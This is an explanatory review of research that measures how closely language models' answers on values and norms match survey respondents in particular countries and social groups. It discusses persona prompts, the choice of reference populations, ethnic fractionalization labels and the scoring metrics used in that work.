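# Measuring how well language models match one national culture, and how that changes when several cultures are involved

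## What it means for a language model to match a culture

Cultural alignment is the degree to which a language model's answers to questions about values, norms or customs match those of a specified human population, called the reference population. In most of this research, the reference population is the inhabitants of one country. Researchers measure alignment by asking a model survey questions that people have already answered and comparing the two sets of answers. Interest in cultural alignment grew as chat models spread around the world, because the best-known models came from a few American companies and were trained mostly on English text. A model that gives one country's answers to everybody may give bad advice to users elsewhere, or put opinions they do not hold into their letters.

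### A question, a prompt and two sets of answers

An international opinion survey asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. In the United States 41.2% of respondents chose the economy, in Turkey 48.67% and in Russia 83.08%. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, put the same question to a chat model made by their employer, Anthropic. The prompt contained only the survey question as written and its answer options. The model gave "A strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. The question has no correct answer, so this is not a mistake in the ordinary sense, but it matches none of the three populations and is much further from the Russian figure than from the American one.

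Durmus and colleagues then opened the prompt with "How would someone from Russia answer the following question". This is a simple persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a person of a given country or background. One question concerned sex between unmarried adults, which respondents could call morally acceptable, morally unacceptable, not a moral issue, or dependent on the situation. About 31% of Americans and a similar share of Russians called it unacceptable. Without a persona, the model gave that option a probability of 0.8% and "Depends on the situation" 67.3%. With the Russian persona, it gave "Morally unacceptable" 73.9%, and its generated text described Russians as tending to be conservative about sexuality and Orthodox Christian morality as forbidding sex outside marriage. It gave "Morally acceptable" only 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians chose that answer. The persona prompt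 therefore produced a caricature of Russian opinion, since more Russians accept such relationships than condemn them.

The percentages in these examples are response distributions, meaning the share of a population, or of a model's answers, that falls on each option of a question. A survey yields one by counting respondents. For a model, researchers can read off the probability it assigns to each option or ask it to write out a list of percentages. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, treat the probabilities as the model's behaviour and the written percentages as its knowledge of a group, and find that the two often favour different options. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, instead ask models to imagine surveying a number of random people on a topic, and count the invented replies for and against.

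Researchers usually take the human answers for this comparison from the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated international survey on topics including religion, family, politics, work and trust. For its seventh edition, which ran from 2017 to 2021, local teams put 259 questions to samples of the general population in the main languages of each region. The samples included 1,200 people in Egypt and 2,596 in the United States. Respondents say, for example, whether most people can be trusted or one needs to be very careful, how important God is in their lives on a scale from 1 to 10, and which qualities children should learn at home, such as obedience, imagination or thrift.

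### What counts as culture

*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) notes that anthropologists have produced hundreds of definitions of culture. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) adopts a common one, a system of meanings, values and practices that a group shares. Few researchers who test language models define culture much more specifically. According to the survey article *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), they leave the term loose and measure some facet of it, such as food and drink or religious practice. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) counts clothing, food and places of worship as parts of culture, yet defines culture alignment by shared beliefs, values and norms alone. In practice, the questions in a test determine what "culture" means in its results.

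It helps to keep three kinds of question apart.

*Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (2024) describes knowledge as information that people acquire through education or practical experience. A question that tests cultural knowledge, such as which dish people eat at a certain festival or when a holiday falls, has an answer that one can look up. A model can pass a test made of such questions as a well-read foreigner could.

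A question of value concerns what people find good, important or desirable. Values can be non-moral, and *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* gives standards of beauty as an example. People in one country often disagree about values, so these questions have a distribution of human answers rather than a single correct one.

A norm is an informal, widely shared rule about behaviour. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports judgements of norms from 25,422 people in 90 societies. Respondents rated 150 combinations of 15 behaviours and 10 situations, such as laughing at a funeral or eating in a library, from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate. Earlier research had found that people within one society mostly agree on such ratings, so an average describes a society's norms better than it describes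 a divided population's opinions on abortion. This survey, the Global Study of Everyday Norms, is the main alternative to the WVS in what follows. Its weakness is that the sample consists largely of students and does not represent whole nations.

*Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) similarly distinguishes benchmarks that treat culture as knowledge from those that treat it as preference, meaning shared values that researchers measure with surveys. Cultural alignment falls under preference, but persona prompts make the distinction less clear. Asking a model for its own view of abortion shows its default answer, while asking how Egyptians would answer tests what it knows about Egyptians, even though the question is about values. Researchers call both cultural alignment, and a model may do well on one and badly on the other.

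### How country comparison became the usual test

Later studies follow much of the approach of Durmus and colleagues, who gathered 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 353 from the WVS and 2,203 from the Global Attitudes surveys of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They chose these questions partly for convenience, which was sensible because social scientists had already carefully drafted and fielded them, the respondents came from many countries, and multiple-choice answers are easy to score. With no persona in the prompt, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Naming a country in the prompt moved the answers towards that country's. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not have this effect, and the answers to questions in Russian were still closer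 to American opinion than to Russian opinion.

These results concern a single model, trained mostly on English text and on feedback mainly from North Americans. The method has been used more widely than the findings. It pools all respondents in a country, and Durmus and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how best to handle disagreement among a country's own inhabitants. The pooled percentages still show how many people chose each option, but not who disagrees with whom. For example, a 60–40 split looks the same whether the disagreement is within every family or between two regions.

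*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) has the best-known map comparing models with countries. The journal version appeared in 2024 and includes results for models from that year. The paper uses the "cultural map" that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from ten questions in the World Values Survey (WVS) and its European counterpart. One axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance and concern for the environment. The other runs from traditional to secular values. Each of 107 countries and territories is a point. Tao and colleagues told five successive GPT models to answer the same ten questions as "an average human being", varied that wording in ten ways for all but the oldest model, and plotted the answers on the map.

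All five models gave answers close to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. Tao and colleagues then used a persona prompt, telling the model that it was a person born and living in a given country. This cut GPT-4o's average distance to the countries from 2.42 to 1.57 and its distance to Jordan to 0.36, but increased its distance to Finland to 2.43. Across the five models, the persona prompt brought the answers closer for 71% to 81% of countries and made no difference or widened the gap for the rest.

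The map is easy to read and has been influential; *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) still places countries and models on the same two axes. But those axes account for only 39% of the variation in people's answers to the ten questions. Showing a country as one point also hides the spread of views within it, so a nation divided evenly between the devout and the secular could sit exactly where a nation of moderates sits. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two refused too many questions to be placed, and the other ten all fell in the self-expression half of the map, which supports the general tilt that Tao and colleagues reported. A model's exact neighbours are less reliable, because a change in the tone of the prompt moved one model by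 2.4 units, about GPT-4o's average distance from a country.

### Three meanings of "multi-culture"

All of this work compares a model with one country at a time. A single-culture setting is a test with one reference population, which is treated as sharing one culture. A multi-culture setting is any test in which more than one culture matters, and researchers use the term for three very different situations.

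"Several cultures" can mean several cultural groups within one country. AlKhamissi and colleagues contrast a working-class person in Aswan, in the south of Egypt, with an upper-middle-class person in Cairo. A test against Egypt as a whole would treat them as one group. Their persona prompts therefore specified region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status, and they compared each answer with that of a real survey participant who fitted the description. As they expected, the models matched people from digitally underrepresented backgrounds less well. Other researchers divide Americans by party, sex and race. Pothugunta and Lalor instead sort whole countries by an index of ethnic diversity, so that Japan counts as single-culture and Malaysia as multi-culture. They then apply cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology that estimates a group's shared answers and how strongly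 its members share them. They pool all the Malaysian respondents, so the test does not compare the model with each cultural group in Malaysia.

A single model may also serve many countries. It must then work out which country is relevant, which can be difficult. Someone who writes in Portuguese may live in Portugal or Brazil, whose people differ in their values, and users seldom state their nationality. Rystrøm and colleagues tested models with the language of the prompt as the only cue, using Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They also examined whether models that handle a language better match its speakers' values more closely. Google's Gemma models did, but OpenAI's models showed no such gain outside English, so fluency in a language doesn't guarantee a match with its speakers' values.

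The last situation is an exchange involving people from different cultures. For example, two colleagues from different countries might ask one assistant whether a junior employee should correct a manager in a meeting. Each may have a clear answer in their own country, but the assistant has to reply to both. *CCD-Bench* (2025) comes close to this case with 2,182 dilemmas in which cultural values conflict. Each dilemma has ten possible answers, written to fit cultural profiles from GLOBE, a research project on values and practices in 62 societies.

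A model can succeed in one of these settings and fail in another. For example, suppose a country has two groups of equal size, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other approve of some practice. National approval is then 50%. A model that predicts 50% approval for the country and for each group matches the national figure exactly but is off by 30 percentage points for each group.

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) used 555 everyday scenarios, each with about 40 ratings from people in the United States. The models came closer to the average American rating than most individual participants did. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro against the 90 societies of the Global Study of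 Everyday Norms. Within a society, the models' estimates followed the human ratings closely, with average correlations between 0.83 and 0.87 (a correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall exactly together). The study also compared societies on one scenario at a time, to test whether the models' estimates reflected where people judged the behaviour more harshly. In this comparison, the average correlation fell to between 0.23 and 0.33.

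Both results can be true because societies agree on so much. If people nearly everywhere rate shouting at a funeral as less acceptable than talking at a party, a model can learn that ranking, repeat it for every country with small changes, and score well in each one. It would still predict poorly how Algeria differs from Brazil.

When a model responds to two colleagues from different cultures, even exact estimates of the response distributions in both their countries would not determine what it should tell them. It might side with one, offer a compromise, or set out both views, and researchers have proposed several targets of this kind under the name of pluralism. No survey supplies the reference answer, because the two colleagues do not form a population that anyone has surveyed.

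## Deciding whose answers count as the culture

The choice of reference population affects a test's result. Researchers usually compare the model with everyone in a country, but they can also compare it with one group within the country, or with several groups separately. Surveys like the WVS allow all three because they record each respondent's age, sex, education and religion along with their answers.

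Pooling the answers of the 1,200 Egyptians in the World Values Survey gives fairly stable percentages, but the largest groups dominate them. If a minority makes up 5% of the population, a model could be completely wrong about that minority and right about everyone else, and its estimate of a national percentage would be off by at most five points.

A researcher can avoid this by choosing a narrower group, such as older women in the south with little schooling, but few respondents will fit it. Dividing the Egyptian respondents by two sexes, three age bands, three levels of education and four regions makes 72 groups of about 17 people each, and a percentage from 17 people has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points. Members of a narrow group also disagree with each other, and pooling their answers hides that disagreement too.

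Comparing several groups shows whether a model matches some people better than others, which the other two choices can't show. But the researcher has to decide beforehand how to divide people, and everyone belongs to several groups. A country whose men and women answer alike may still split sharply by religion. The researcher also has to decide how much each group counts. A survey of 30 countries can weight every country equally or by population, and weighting by population makes Germany's answers count far more than Iceland's.

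### The dispute over national culture

Whether a country is a sensible default depends on how much people's values vary between countries compared with within them. Social scientists argued about this long before anyone tested a language model.

In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, the psychologists Fischer and Schwartz (2011) used three data sets to argue against treating nations as cultures. The first contained answers from 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries to the Schwartz Value Survey, a questionnaire about what people consider important in life. The second came from representative samples in 19 European countries, 42,359 people in all, who answered the Portrait Values Questionnaire. In it, respondents read descriptions of imaginary people, such as someone who thinks it important to be rich, and rate how much each one resembles them. The third contained WVS answers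 from 84,887 people in 62 countries.

Fischer and Schwartz found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People almost everywhere rated values connected with autonomy, close relationships and competence as highly important. Only conformity values looked like good candidates for measuring culture as something a society's members share. They concluded that the results refute "strong claims that culture determines values".

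Fischer and Schwartz ruled out two ways in which surveys might conceal national differences. The first is that people may judge themselves against their neighbours, so that someone of average obedience in a very obedient country reports being average. The second is that some populations may prefer the ends of a scale and others the middle. But whether survey answers can be compared fairly across countries remains a wider problem.

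The best-known reply comes from Akaliyski, Welzel, Bond and Minkov. Christian Welzel is one of the two political scientists who drew the cultural map described earlier, and a vice-president of the association that runs the WVS. Welzel (2021) summarises their argument in *Nationology*, which is that culture is collective by definition, so differences between individuals are the wrong thing to look at. They compare a nation to a gravitational field that pulls the people who grow up in it towards a central tendency, with subcultures moving within its orbit.

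When they averaged WVS answers by town or region, differences between nations explained most of the remaining variation. They also plotted groups from within five large countries, and each country's groups formed a distinct cluster. Ethnic, linguistic, religious and socio-demographic categories explained a negligible amount beyond what nations did.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because one measures variation among individuals and the other measures variation among group averages. Suppose differences between countries account for 10% of the variation in people's answers, differences between towns in the same country for 2%, and differences between people in the same town for 88%. Averaging the answers of 100 people in each town shrinks the last part to a hundredth of its size, 0.88, and leaves the other two unchanged. Country then accounts for 10 parts out of 12.88, or 78%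 of the variation among town averages, compared with 10% of the variation among individuals in the same data.

Which figure matters depends on the model's task. A country is an excellent guide to the average opinion of one of its towns. But a chat model usually talks to one person at a time, and for that task the smaller figure is the relevant one. Welzel describes what averaging removes as random noise and arbitrary variation. Some of it surely is noise, such as a tired respondent ticking the wrong box, but averaging also removes lasting disagreements, such as those between a devout woman and her atheist neighbour.

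Countries differ more over religion and sexual morality than over science or the economy, so a questionnaire with many questions on the first two topics makes national differences look larger.

### Thirty countries, fifteen social variables and ten models

Until recently, nearly all studies comparing models with survey respondents across countries grouped those respondents only by country. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) also grouped respondents in other ways. It used the eleventh wave of the European Social Survey (ESS), which covered 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. The ESS surveys people aged 15 and over who live in private households, so its national samples leave out people in prisons and care homes.

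They chose 47 questions on values and opinions, including the 21 items of the Portrait Values Questionnaire and questions on trust, climate change, gay rights, gender equality and the European Union. They also had each respondent's country of residence and 15 socio-demographic variables, such as education, income, occupation, religion, generation and daily time online. They adjusted each national sample to represent its own population, but deliberately did not weight countries by size.

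The ten commercial models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, with Mistral Medium 3.5 counted twice because it was tested at two levels of reasoning effort. Wightman and colleagues asked each model every question 20 times, in English and without a persona, and kept the most common answer. They then dropped eight questions that at least one model refused every time. Most of these were about controversial subjects or particular institutions, and one was about how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work. The main comparison therefore leaves out some of the most divisive questions.

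Their alignment score compares a model with one person. For each question it is

1 − |person's answer − model's answer| ÷ number of answer options,

and the person's score is the average over all questions. If a respondent picks 2 on a five-point scale and the model picks 4, the score for that question is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. A group's score is the average of its members' scores.

Under this formula, answers at opposite ends of a five-point scale still score 0.2, so a score of 0.6 does not mean agreement on 60% of the questions. A model that always picks the middle of the scale scores at least 0.6 with everyone. If half of a group answers 1 and the other half 5, no single answer can average more than 0.6 for that group, whereas an answer can average 1 for a unanimous group. A low score may therefore mean that the group disagrees with the model or that its members disagree with each other.

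Overall scores ranged from 0.581 for GPT-5.5 to 0.745 for Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 4.7's score may partly reflect caution, since it was one of two models that tended to answer at the midpoint. When Wightman and colleagues accounted for variation in the models' repeated answers, the absolute scores changed considerably, but the differences between groups of people remained stable. They also scored a hypothetical model that always chose the midpoint, and its pattern could not explain the main group differences. The differences between groups are therefore more reliable than the ranking of models.

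The widest gap was between countries. Swedish respondents scored 0.0896 higher than Bulgarian ones on average across the ten models, a little under half a step per question on a five-point scale. Scandinavian and central European countries scored highest, and some Balkan and Baltic countries scored lowest.

Religion produced the widest gap among the social variables. Protestants scored 0.051 above Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians, about a quarter of a step. Muslims had the lowest average of any social group, 0.035 below the population average. In general, people who were more religious scored lower than those who were less religious.

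Income came next. Respondents who felt most comfortable with their household's income scored 0.0385 higher than those who felt least comfortable. Scores also rose with education, with a noticeable jump from a master's degree to a doctorate. White-collar workers scored higher than others, and the unemployed tended to score lower. Women scored 0.0095 higher than men.

Some results do not fit the idea that models share the views of prosperous city people. Respondents on farms or in the countryside scored 0.0145 above average, the highest of any type of place. The heaviest and lightest internet users both scored well. Wightman and colleagues suggest that heavy users may have written more of the text that models learn from, but that cannot explain why the lightest users scored well.

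#### Separating country from social position

Sweden might score higher than Bulgaria only because it has more graduates and fewer Orthodox Christians. A respondent's country overlaps with social variables such as education and religion. From the social variables alone, a statistical model identified the right country out of 30 for 35% of respondents, compared with about 3% by chance.

Wightman and colleagues therefore reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same social mix as the whole sample. This gave more weight to people who were unusual for their own country but common elsewhere. The differences between countries hardly shrank. The standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 0.0231 to 0.0228 for DeepSeek V4, so the social mix, at least as these 15 variables describe it, does not account for the country gaps.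 However, the reweighting balanced religious denomination less well than the other variables, and the social gaps were widest for religion, so some of what looks like a country effect may still be an effect of religion.

They then predicted each respondent's alignment score from country, from the social variables, and from both, testing the predictions on people whose data had not been used to fit the statistical model. Country alone accounted for 7.3% of the variation in scores for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other models. For every language model, country predicted scores about as well as all 15 social variables together, or better. Country and social variables combined accounted for much more of the variation than either did alone, from 27.8% for DeepSeek V4 to 42.8% for Claude Opus 4.7.

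These results don't fully support either side of the older dispute. Social categories added substantially to what country explained, but they could not replace it. More than half of the variation remained unexplained for every model, so two people of the same country, generation, faith, income and schooling can still differ considerably in how closely their answers match the same chatbot's.

Psychologists also disagree about whether social variables such as age and education affect values in the same way everywhere. Wightman and colleagues got only a moderate improvement from letting each variable's effect differ by country, so these variables seem to affect values in broadly the same way across Europe.

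The figures measure how close respondents' answers are to a model's, so they don't establish how much values vary within a country. If a model answers 3 on a five-point scale, a respondent who answers 1 and another who answers 5 get the same score, even though they disagree as much as the scale allows. A country could therefore be deeply divided and still have nearly uniform alignment scores.

When Wightman and colleagues repeated the prediction with only the 21 items of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, country lost much of its importance. For the GPT and DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium, it accounted for much less than the social variables did. Country remained well ahead only for Claude Opus 4.6. The weaker role of country agrees with what Fischer and Schwartz found in their European data, which came from the same questionnaire. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the wider set of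 questions, on matters such as climate change and gender equality, may mainly reflect a country's political climate and media.

The best reference population for a test therefore depends on its questions. A country is a reasonable unit for opinions on public issues but a weaker one for abstract personal values, where a test that reports only country averages will miss larger differences inside the country. All of this evidence comes from Europe and Israel, and it relies on English prompts and multiple-choice answers. Country might well matter more in a sample that included Nigeria and Japan.

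### Labelling a country "single-culture" or "multi-culture"

Pothugunta and Lalor compared how strongly people and models agree within ten countries. They used the ethnic fractionalization index to label which countries hold several cultures. The index is the probability that two people picked at random from a population belong to different ethnic groups.

The index is 1 minus the sum of the squares of each group's share of the population. In a country with groups of 70% and 30%, two random people both belong to the larger group with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both to the smaller with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The probability that they belong to the same group is therefore 0.58, and the index is 0.42, the probability that they belong to different groups. A country with a single group scores 0, and one with many small groups scores close to 1.

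Pothugunta and Lalor took their scores from a 2003 list by the economist Alberto Alesina and colleagues, which used ethnic shares from around 2000.

| Country | Index | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.011 | single-culture |
| Netherlands | 0.105 | single-culture |
| Armenia | 0.127 | single-culture |
| Greece | 0.157 | single-culture |
| Germany | 0.168 | single-culture |
| United States | 0.491 | multi-culture |
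| Mexico | 0.542 | multi-culture |
| Malaysia | 0.588 | multi-culture |
| Colombia | 0.601 | multi-culture |
| Peru | 0.657 | multi-culture |

The probability that two randomly chosen people belong to different ethnic groups is about two in three in Peru and about one in 90 in Japan. None of the ten countries has a probability between 0.168 and 0.491, so Pothugunta and Lalor did not have to choose an exact cutoff within that gap to separate single-culture countries from multi-culture ones.

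Countries with very different ethnic makeups can have almost the same index. A country split evenly between two groups scores 0.50, and a country where one group has 70% and thirty minorities have 1% each scores 0.507, although their politics and daily life are probably nothing alike. The index also depends on who counts as a group. If a census divides the 30% minority of the earlier example into two groups of 15%, the index rises from 0.42 to 0.465, even though the population and its views haven't changed. The ethnic shares are also about two decades older than the survey answers that Pothugunta and Lalor analysed.

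Four of the five multi-culture countries are in the Americas and three of the five single-culture countries are in the European Union, so a difference between the two groups could reflect region, wealth or history rather than ethnic variety.

#### Ethnic variety and variety of values

The more serious problem is that the label equates ethnic variety with cultural variety. *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2017) tested whether the two go together, using survey answers on norms, values and attitudes from 76 countries. Wacziarg had also helped compile the 2003 list of ethnic scores. The three economists found that a person's ethnic group helps predict their values, but that only a small part of the cultural variety within a country is between ethnic groups rather than within them. They concluded that ethnic diversity and cultural diversity are unrelated,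 so a country's ethnic mix doesn't predict how much its people disagree over values.

Ethnicity can predict values and yet explain little of their variety. The fractionalization formula shows why when it is applied to answers instead of ethnic groups. In a country with two equally large groups, for example, 55% of one and 45% of the other might approve of some practice. A large survey would easily detect this ten-point gap. But two people picked at random from the whole country disagree with probability 0.50, and two people from the same group disagree with probability 0.495, so ethnicity accounts for only 1% of the disagreement. If the groups approve at 80% and 20% instead, two members of the same group disagree with probability 0.32, and ethnicity accounts for 36% of the disagreement. The finding of Desmet and colleagues means that most countries are much closer to the first case than the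 second.

The Ghent data also support this, at least for closeness to models. Respondents who did not feel part of their country's ethnic majority scored only 0.01 below average, a much smaller gap than between Protestants and Muslims. Germany counts as a single-culture country on the index, although its people include Protestants, Catholics, Muslims and many with no religion.

A general result across 76 countries need not hold in each of them. Malaysia's constitution defines a Malay as someone who professes Islam, so answers about religion probably do follow ethnic lines there. This is a reason to check each country's answers before labelling the country. A country's ethnic index is the same for every question, but disagreement varies by question. A population that splits 50–50 on abortion and 95–5 on whether children should learn good manners has disagreement scores of 0.50 and 0.095, whatever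 the respondents' ethnic origins.

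## Scoring a model against one country

Scoring a model against a reference country takes five steps: choosing the questions, prompting the model, collecting its answers, comparing them with answers from people in that country, and averaging the results over all the questions. Researchers carry out these steps differently, and some of their choices change which country a model seems to match best.

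### Choosing questions and collecting answers

Few researchers use the whole World Values Survey. AlKhamissi and colleagues picked 30 of its 259 questions, looking for ones that people from different cultures might answer differently. The risk that a model will refuse to answer also limits which questions researchers can use. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) took into account that some survey questions are more likely than others to trigger a model's safety filters. Avoiding sensitive questions gives a more complete set of answers but may leave out some of the subjects on which countries differ most.

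AlKhamissi and colleagues matched 303 Egyptian respondents with 303 Americans whose profiles differed only in region. They told each model to answer as one of these people, put every question in four wordings, and collected five answers to each wording. This produced 181,800 answers per country for each model in each language. They took the most common answer from each set of five and compared it with the real respondent's answer. They also dropped every case in which the matched Egyptian and American had given the same answer, because it can't show whether a model distinguishes the two countries. Dropping these cases makes the test harder, so its scores are not comparable with those of studies that keep every question.

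The human answers also need preparation. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares models with public opinion in Asia, codes each respondent's chosen option as 1 and the other options as 0. It then averages these numbers across respondents, using the survey's weights to correct for groups that the sample over- or under-represents.

### Getting a distribution out of a model

A researcher can obtain a model's response distribution by reading the probabilities it assigns to the answer options, asking it for written percentages, or asking it the same question many times and counting the answers.

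Sampling a model's answer repeatedly gives roughly the same distribution as reading its option probabilities. If a model gives option B a probability of 65%, it will choose B in about 65 of 100 samples. This holds only at the standard "temperature", the setting that controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. Lower temperatures make the most likely answer more frequent, and at zero the model always gives it. Taking a majority vote, as AlKhamissi and colleagues did, also discards the spread of the answers.

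The percentages a model writes can differ considerably from the probabilities it assigns to the answer options. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a WVS question on how important family is. The option probabilities are 21% for "very important" and 65% for "rather important", while the written percentages are 40% and 35%. Such a model would itself answer "rather important", but would predict that most people choose one of these two answers, with "very important" slightly ahead.

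Liu and colleagues compared the two methods, written percentages and option probabilities, on 66 countries and territories, telling three open models to answer as a typical respondent from each. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the written percentages scored between 0.843 and 0.875 on average and the option probabilities between 0.765 and 0.804. The two methods' most likely answers were about equally close to the most common human answer, so the written percentages scored higher because they were more spread out, as human opinion is.

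Spreading answers out can also raise a score for the wrong reason. When Liu and colleagues left out the persona, the written percentages of one model, OLMo 3.1 32B, matched Mongolia better than any other country except one. The model had seen almost no Mongolian text in training. Mongolians' answers happen to be spread almost evenly over the options, and so were the model's. Liu and colleagues also calculated the score of a perfectly even spread, which contains no information about any country:

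| | Mongolia | United States | Myanmar |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo's written percentages | 0.888 | 0.892 | 0.767 |
| Perfectly even spread | 0.863 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Difference | 0.025 | 0.092 | 0.017 |

OLMo's raw scores for Mongolia and the United States are almost the same, but its margin over an even spread of answers is nearly four times as large for the United States. Most of its apparent match with Mongolia therefore comes from Mongolian opinion being more evenly spread than American opinion.

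To correct this, Liu and colleagues mixed the two distributions, choosing the proportions so that the model's own most likely answer usually stayed first. They then ranked the countries again for six models. Compared with the ranking from written percentages alone, Mongolia fell by an average of 11.3 places, and under OLMo it went from second to tenth. The Netherlands rose by an average of 15.2 places and Germany by 12.2. The overall order stayed similar, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.99 for the six models. The United States stayed near the top, and Egypt and Myanmar stayed near the bottom.

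The new ranking isn't necessarily the true one. Liu and colleagues gave equal weight to matching human opinion and matching the model's own most likely answer, and a different balance would move the countries in the middle of the ranking again. Researchers who claim that a model is closer to Germany than to Mexico therefore need to report how they obtained the model's answers.

### Three scores and a divided country

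The simplest score compares averages. For a question with n ordered options, it is

1 − |model's average answer − country's average answer| ÷ (n − 1).

A model gets full marks if its average equals the country's, even if the answers are spread differently around that average. AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the same formula to one respondent at a time, much as the Ghent per-person score does, so near misses earned partial credit. They also calculated the percentage of answers that were exactly right. For Egypt, GPT-3.5 scored higher with partial credit, at 48.6% against 47.8% for AceGPT, a model with extra training in Arabic, but AceGPT had more exact matches, at 29.7% against 26.0%.

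Durmus and colleagues compared whole distributions instead. Their score is one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, averaged over the questions. Call the country's distribution P, the model's distribution Q, and the average of the two M. The score for one question is

1 − √(½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)),

where D(P‖M) is the sum, over all options, of p × log₂(p ÷ m), and p and m are the option's shares in P and M. The score is 1 when the model and the country put the same share on every option, and 0 when they have no option in common.

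Suppose a country is split evenly between answers 1 and 5 on a five-point scale, and a model always answers 3. Both averages are 3, so the model gets a perfect score of 1 on a comparison of average answers, although nobody in the country chose 3.

For the Jensen-Shannon score, P has 0.5 on option 1 and 0.5 on option 5, and Q has 1 on option 3. M therefore has 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 on options 1, 3 and 5. Every share in P is twice the corresponding share in M, and the logarithm of 2 to base 2 is 1, so D(P‖M) is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. D(Q‖M) is also 1. The distance is √(½ + ½) = 1 and the score is 0, the worst possible. (Some software uses natural logarithms, which would turn this 0 into 0.17, so scores from different studies are comparable only if the logarithms are the same.)

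The Jensen-Shannon score ignores the order of the options. If everyone in another country answered 4, a model that always chose 3 would score 0, and so would a model that always chose 1. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), a study of American public opinion, therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. In the divided country, all of the model's answers would have to move two steps out of a possible four, so the score would be 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Liu and colleagues used this score for their country rankings.

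Here is how four models would score against the divided country:

| Model's answers | Average answer | Jensen-Shannon | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Always 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 20% on each option | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Half 1, half 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only the last model describes the country correctly, and it gets full marks on all three scores. The scores rank the other models differently. A model that takes one side's view gets a better Jensen-Shannon score than one that takes the middle position, or even one that spreads its answers evenly. The one-sided and middle models get equally good Wasserstein scores. Comparing averages is therefore safer for widely shared norms than for questions that divide a country.

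The cultural map of Inglehart and Welzel yields the third kind of score, a distance between two points. To draw it, researchers put the answers to the ten questions on a common scale and use principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combinations of questions on which people's answers vary most. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026), which repeats the procedure of Tao and colleagues, fits these combinations to individual respondents and then averages the respondents' positions by country. The model's answers go through the same calculation. If the country is at (x₁, y₁) and the model at (x₂, y₂), the distance is

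√((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²),

so 0 is a perfect match and there is no fixed maximum.

A model with the same general outlook as a country scores well on distance even if it gets individual questions wrong, because an answer that is too religious on one question can cancel out one that is too secular on another. Like the average-answer score, the map also hides divisions within a country.

Researchers also draw the map differently. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* includes only the 88 countries with complete data on all ten questions, whereas Tao and colleagues included 107. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* gives every component of an axis equal weight instead of estimating how much each question should count, so that people and models are scored by the same calculation. A distance of 1.5 may therefore mean different things in two papers. Even on one map, the nearest country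 can change from one model to the next. Among four models released within about a year, Tao and colleagues found that the nearest country was Sweden for GPT-3.5 Turbo, Australia for GPT-4, the Netherlands for GPT-4 Turbo and Finland for GPT-4o.

### Tests with an answer key

Tests of local knowledge and customs, unlike surveys of values, have an answer key, so researchers can count how often a model is right.

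*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent test of everyday knowledge, a public contest. The contest extended an earlier question set called BLEnD to 33 language-culture pairs, such as Basque in the Basque Country or Tamil in Sri Lanka. The questions cover food, sport, family, education, work and holidays. One asks when people in a region typically have dinner. For each newly added pair, at least five local people wrote answers without using search engines or language models.

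GPT-4.1, which the organisers ran with a simple prompt for comparison, averaged 59.5% on short answers and 92.7% on four-option multiple-choice questions. The best contestants scored 59.5% and 94.8%. The gap was especially wide for Morocco, where GPT-4.1 got 43.4% of the short answers right in English and 84.9% of the multiple-choice questions. Guessing accounts for part of the difference, since a random guess has a one in four chance of being right. The wrong options also came from other countries, so a model could often succeed by recognising which answer sounded Moroccan. Users who ask an assistant for advice don't supply four options, so the short-answer score is probably closer to ordinary use.

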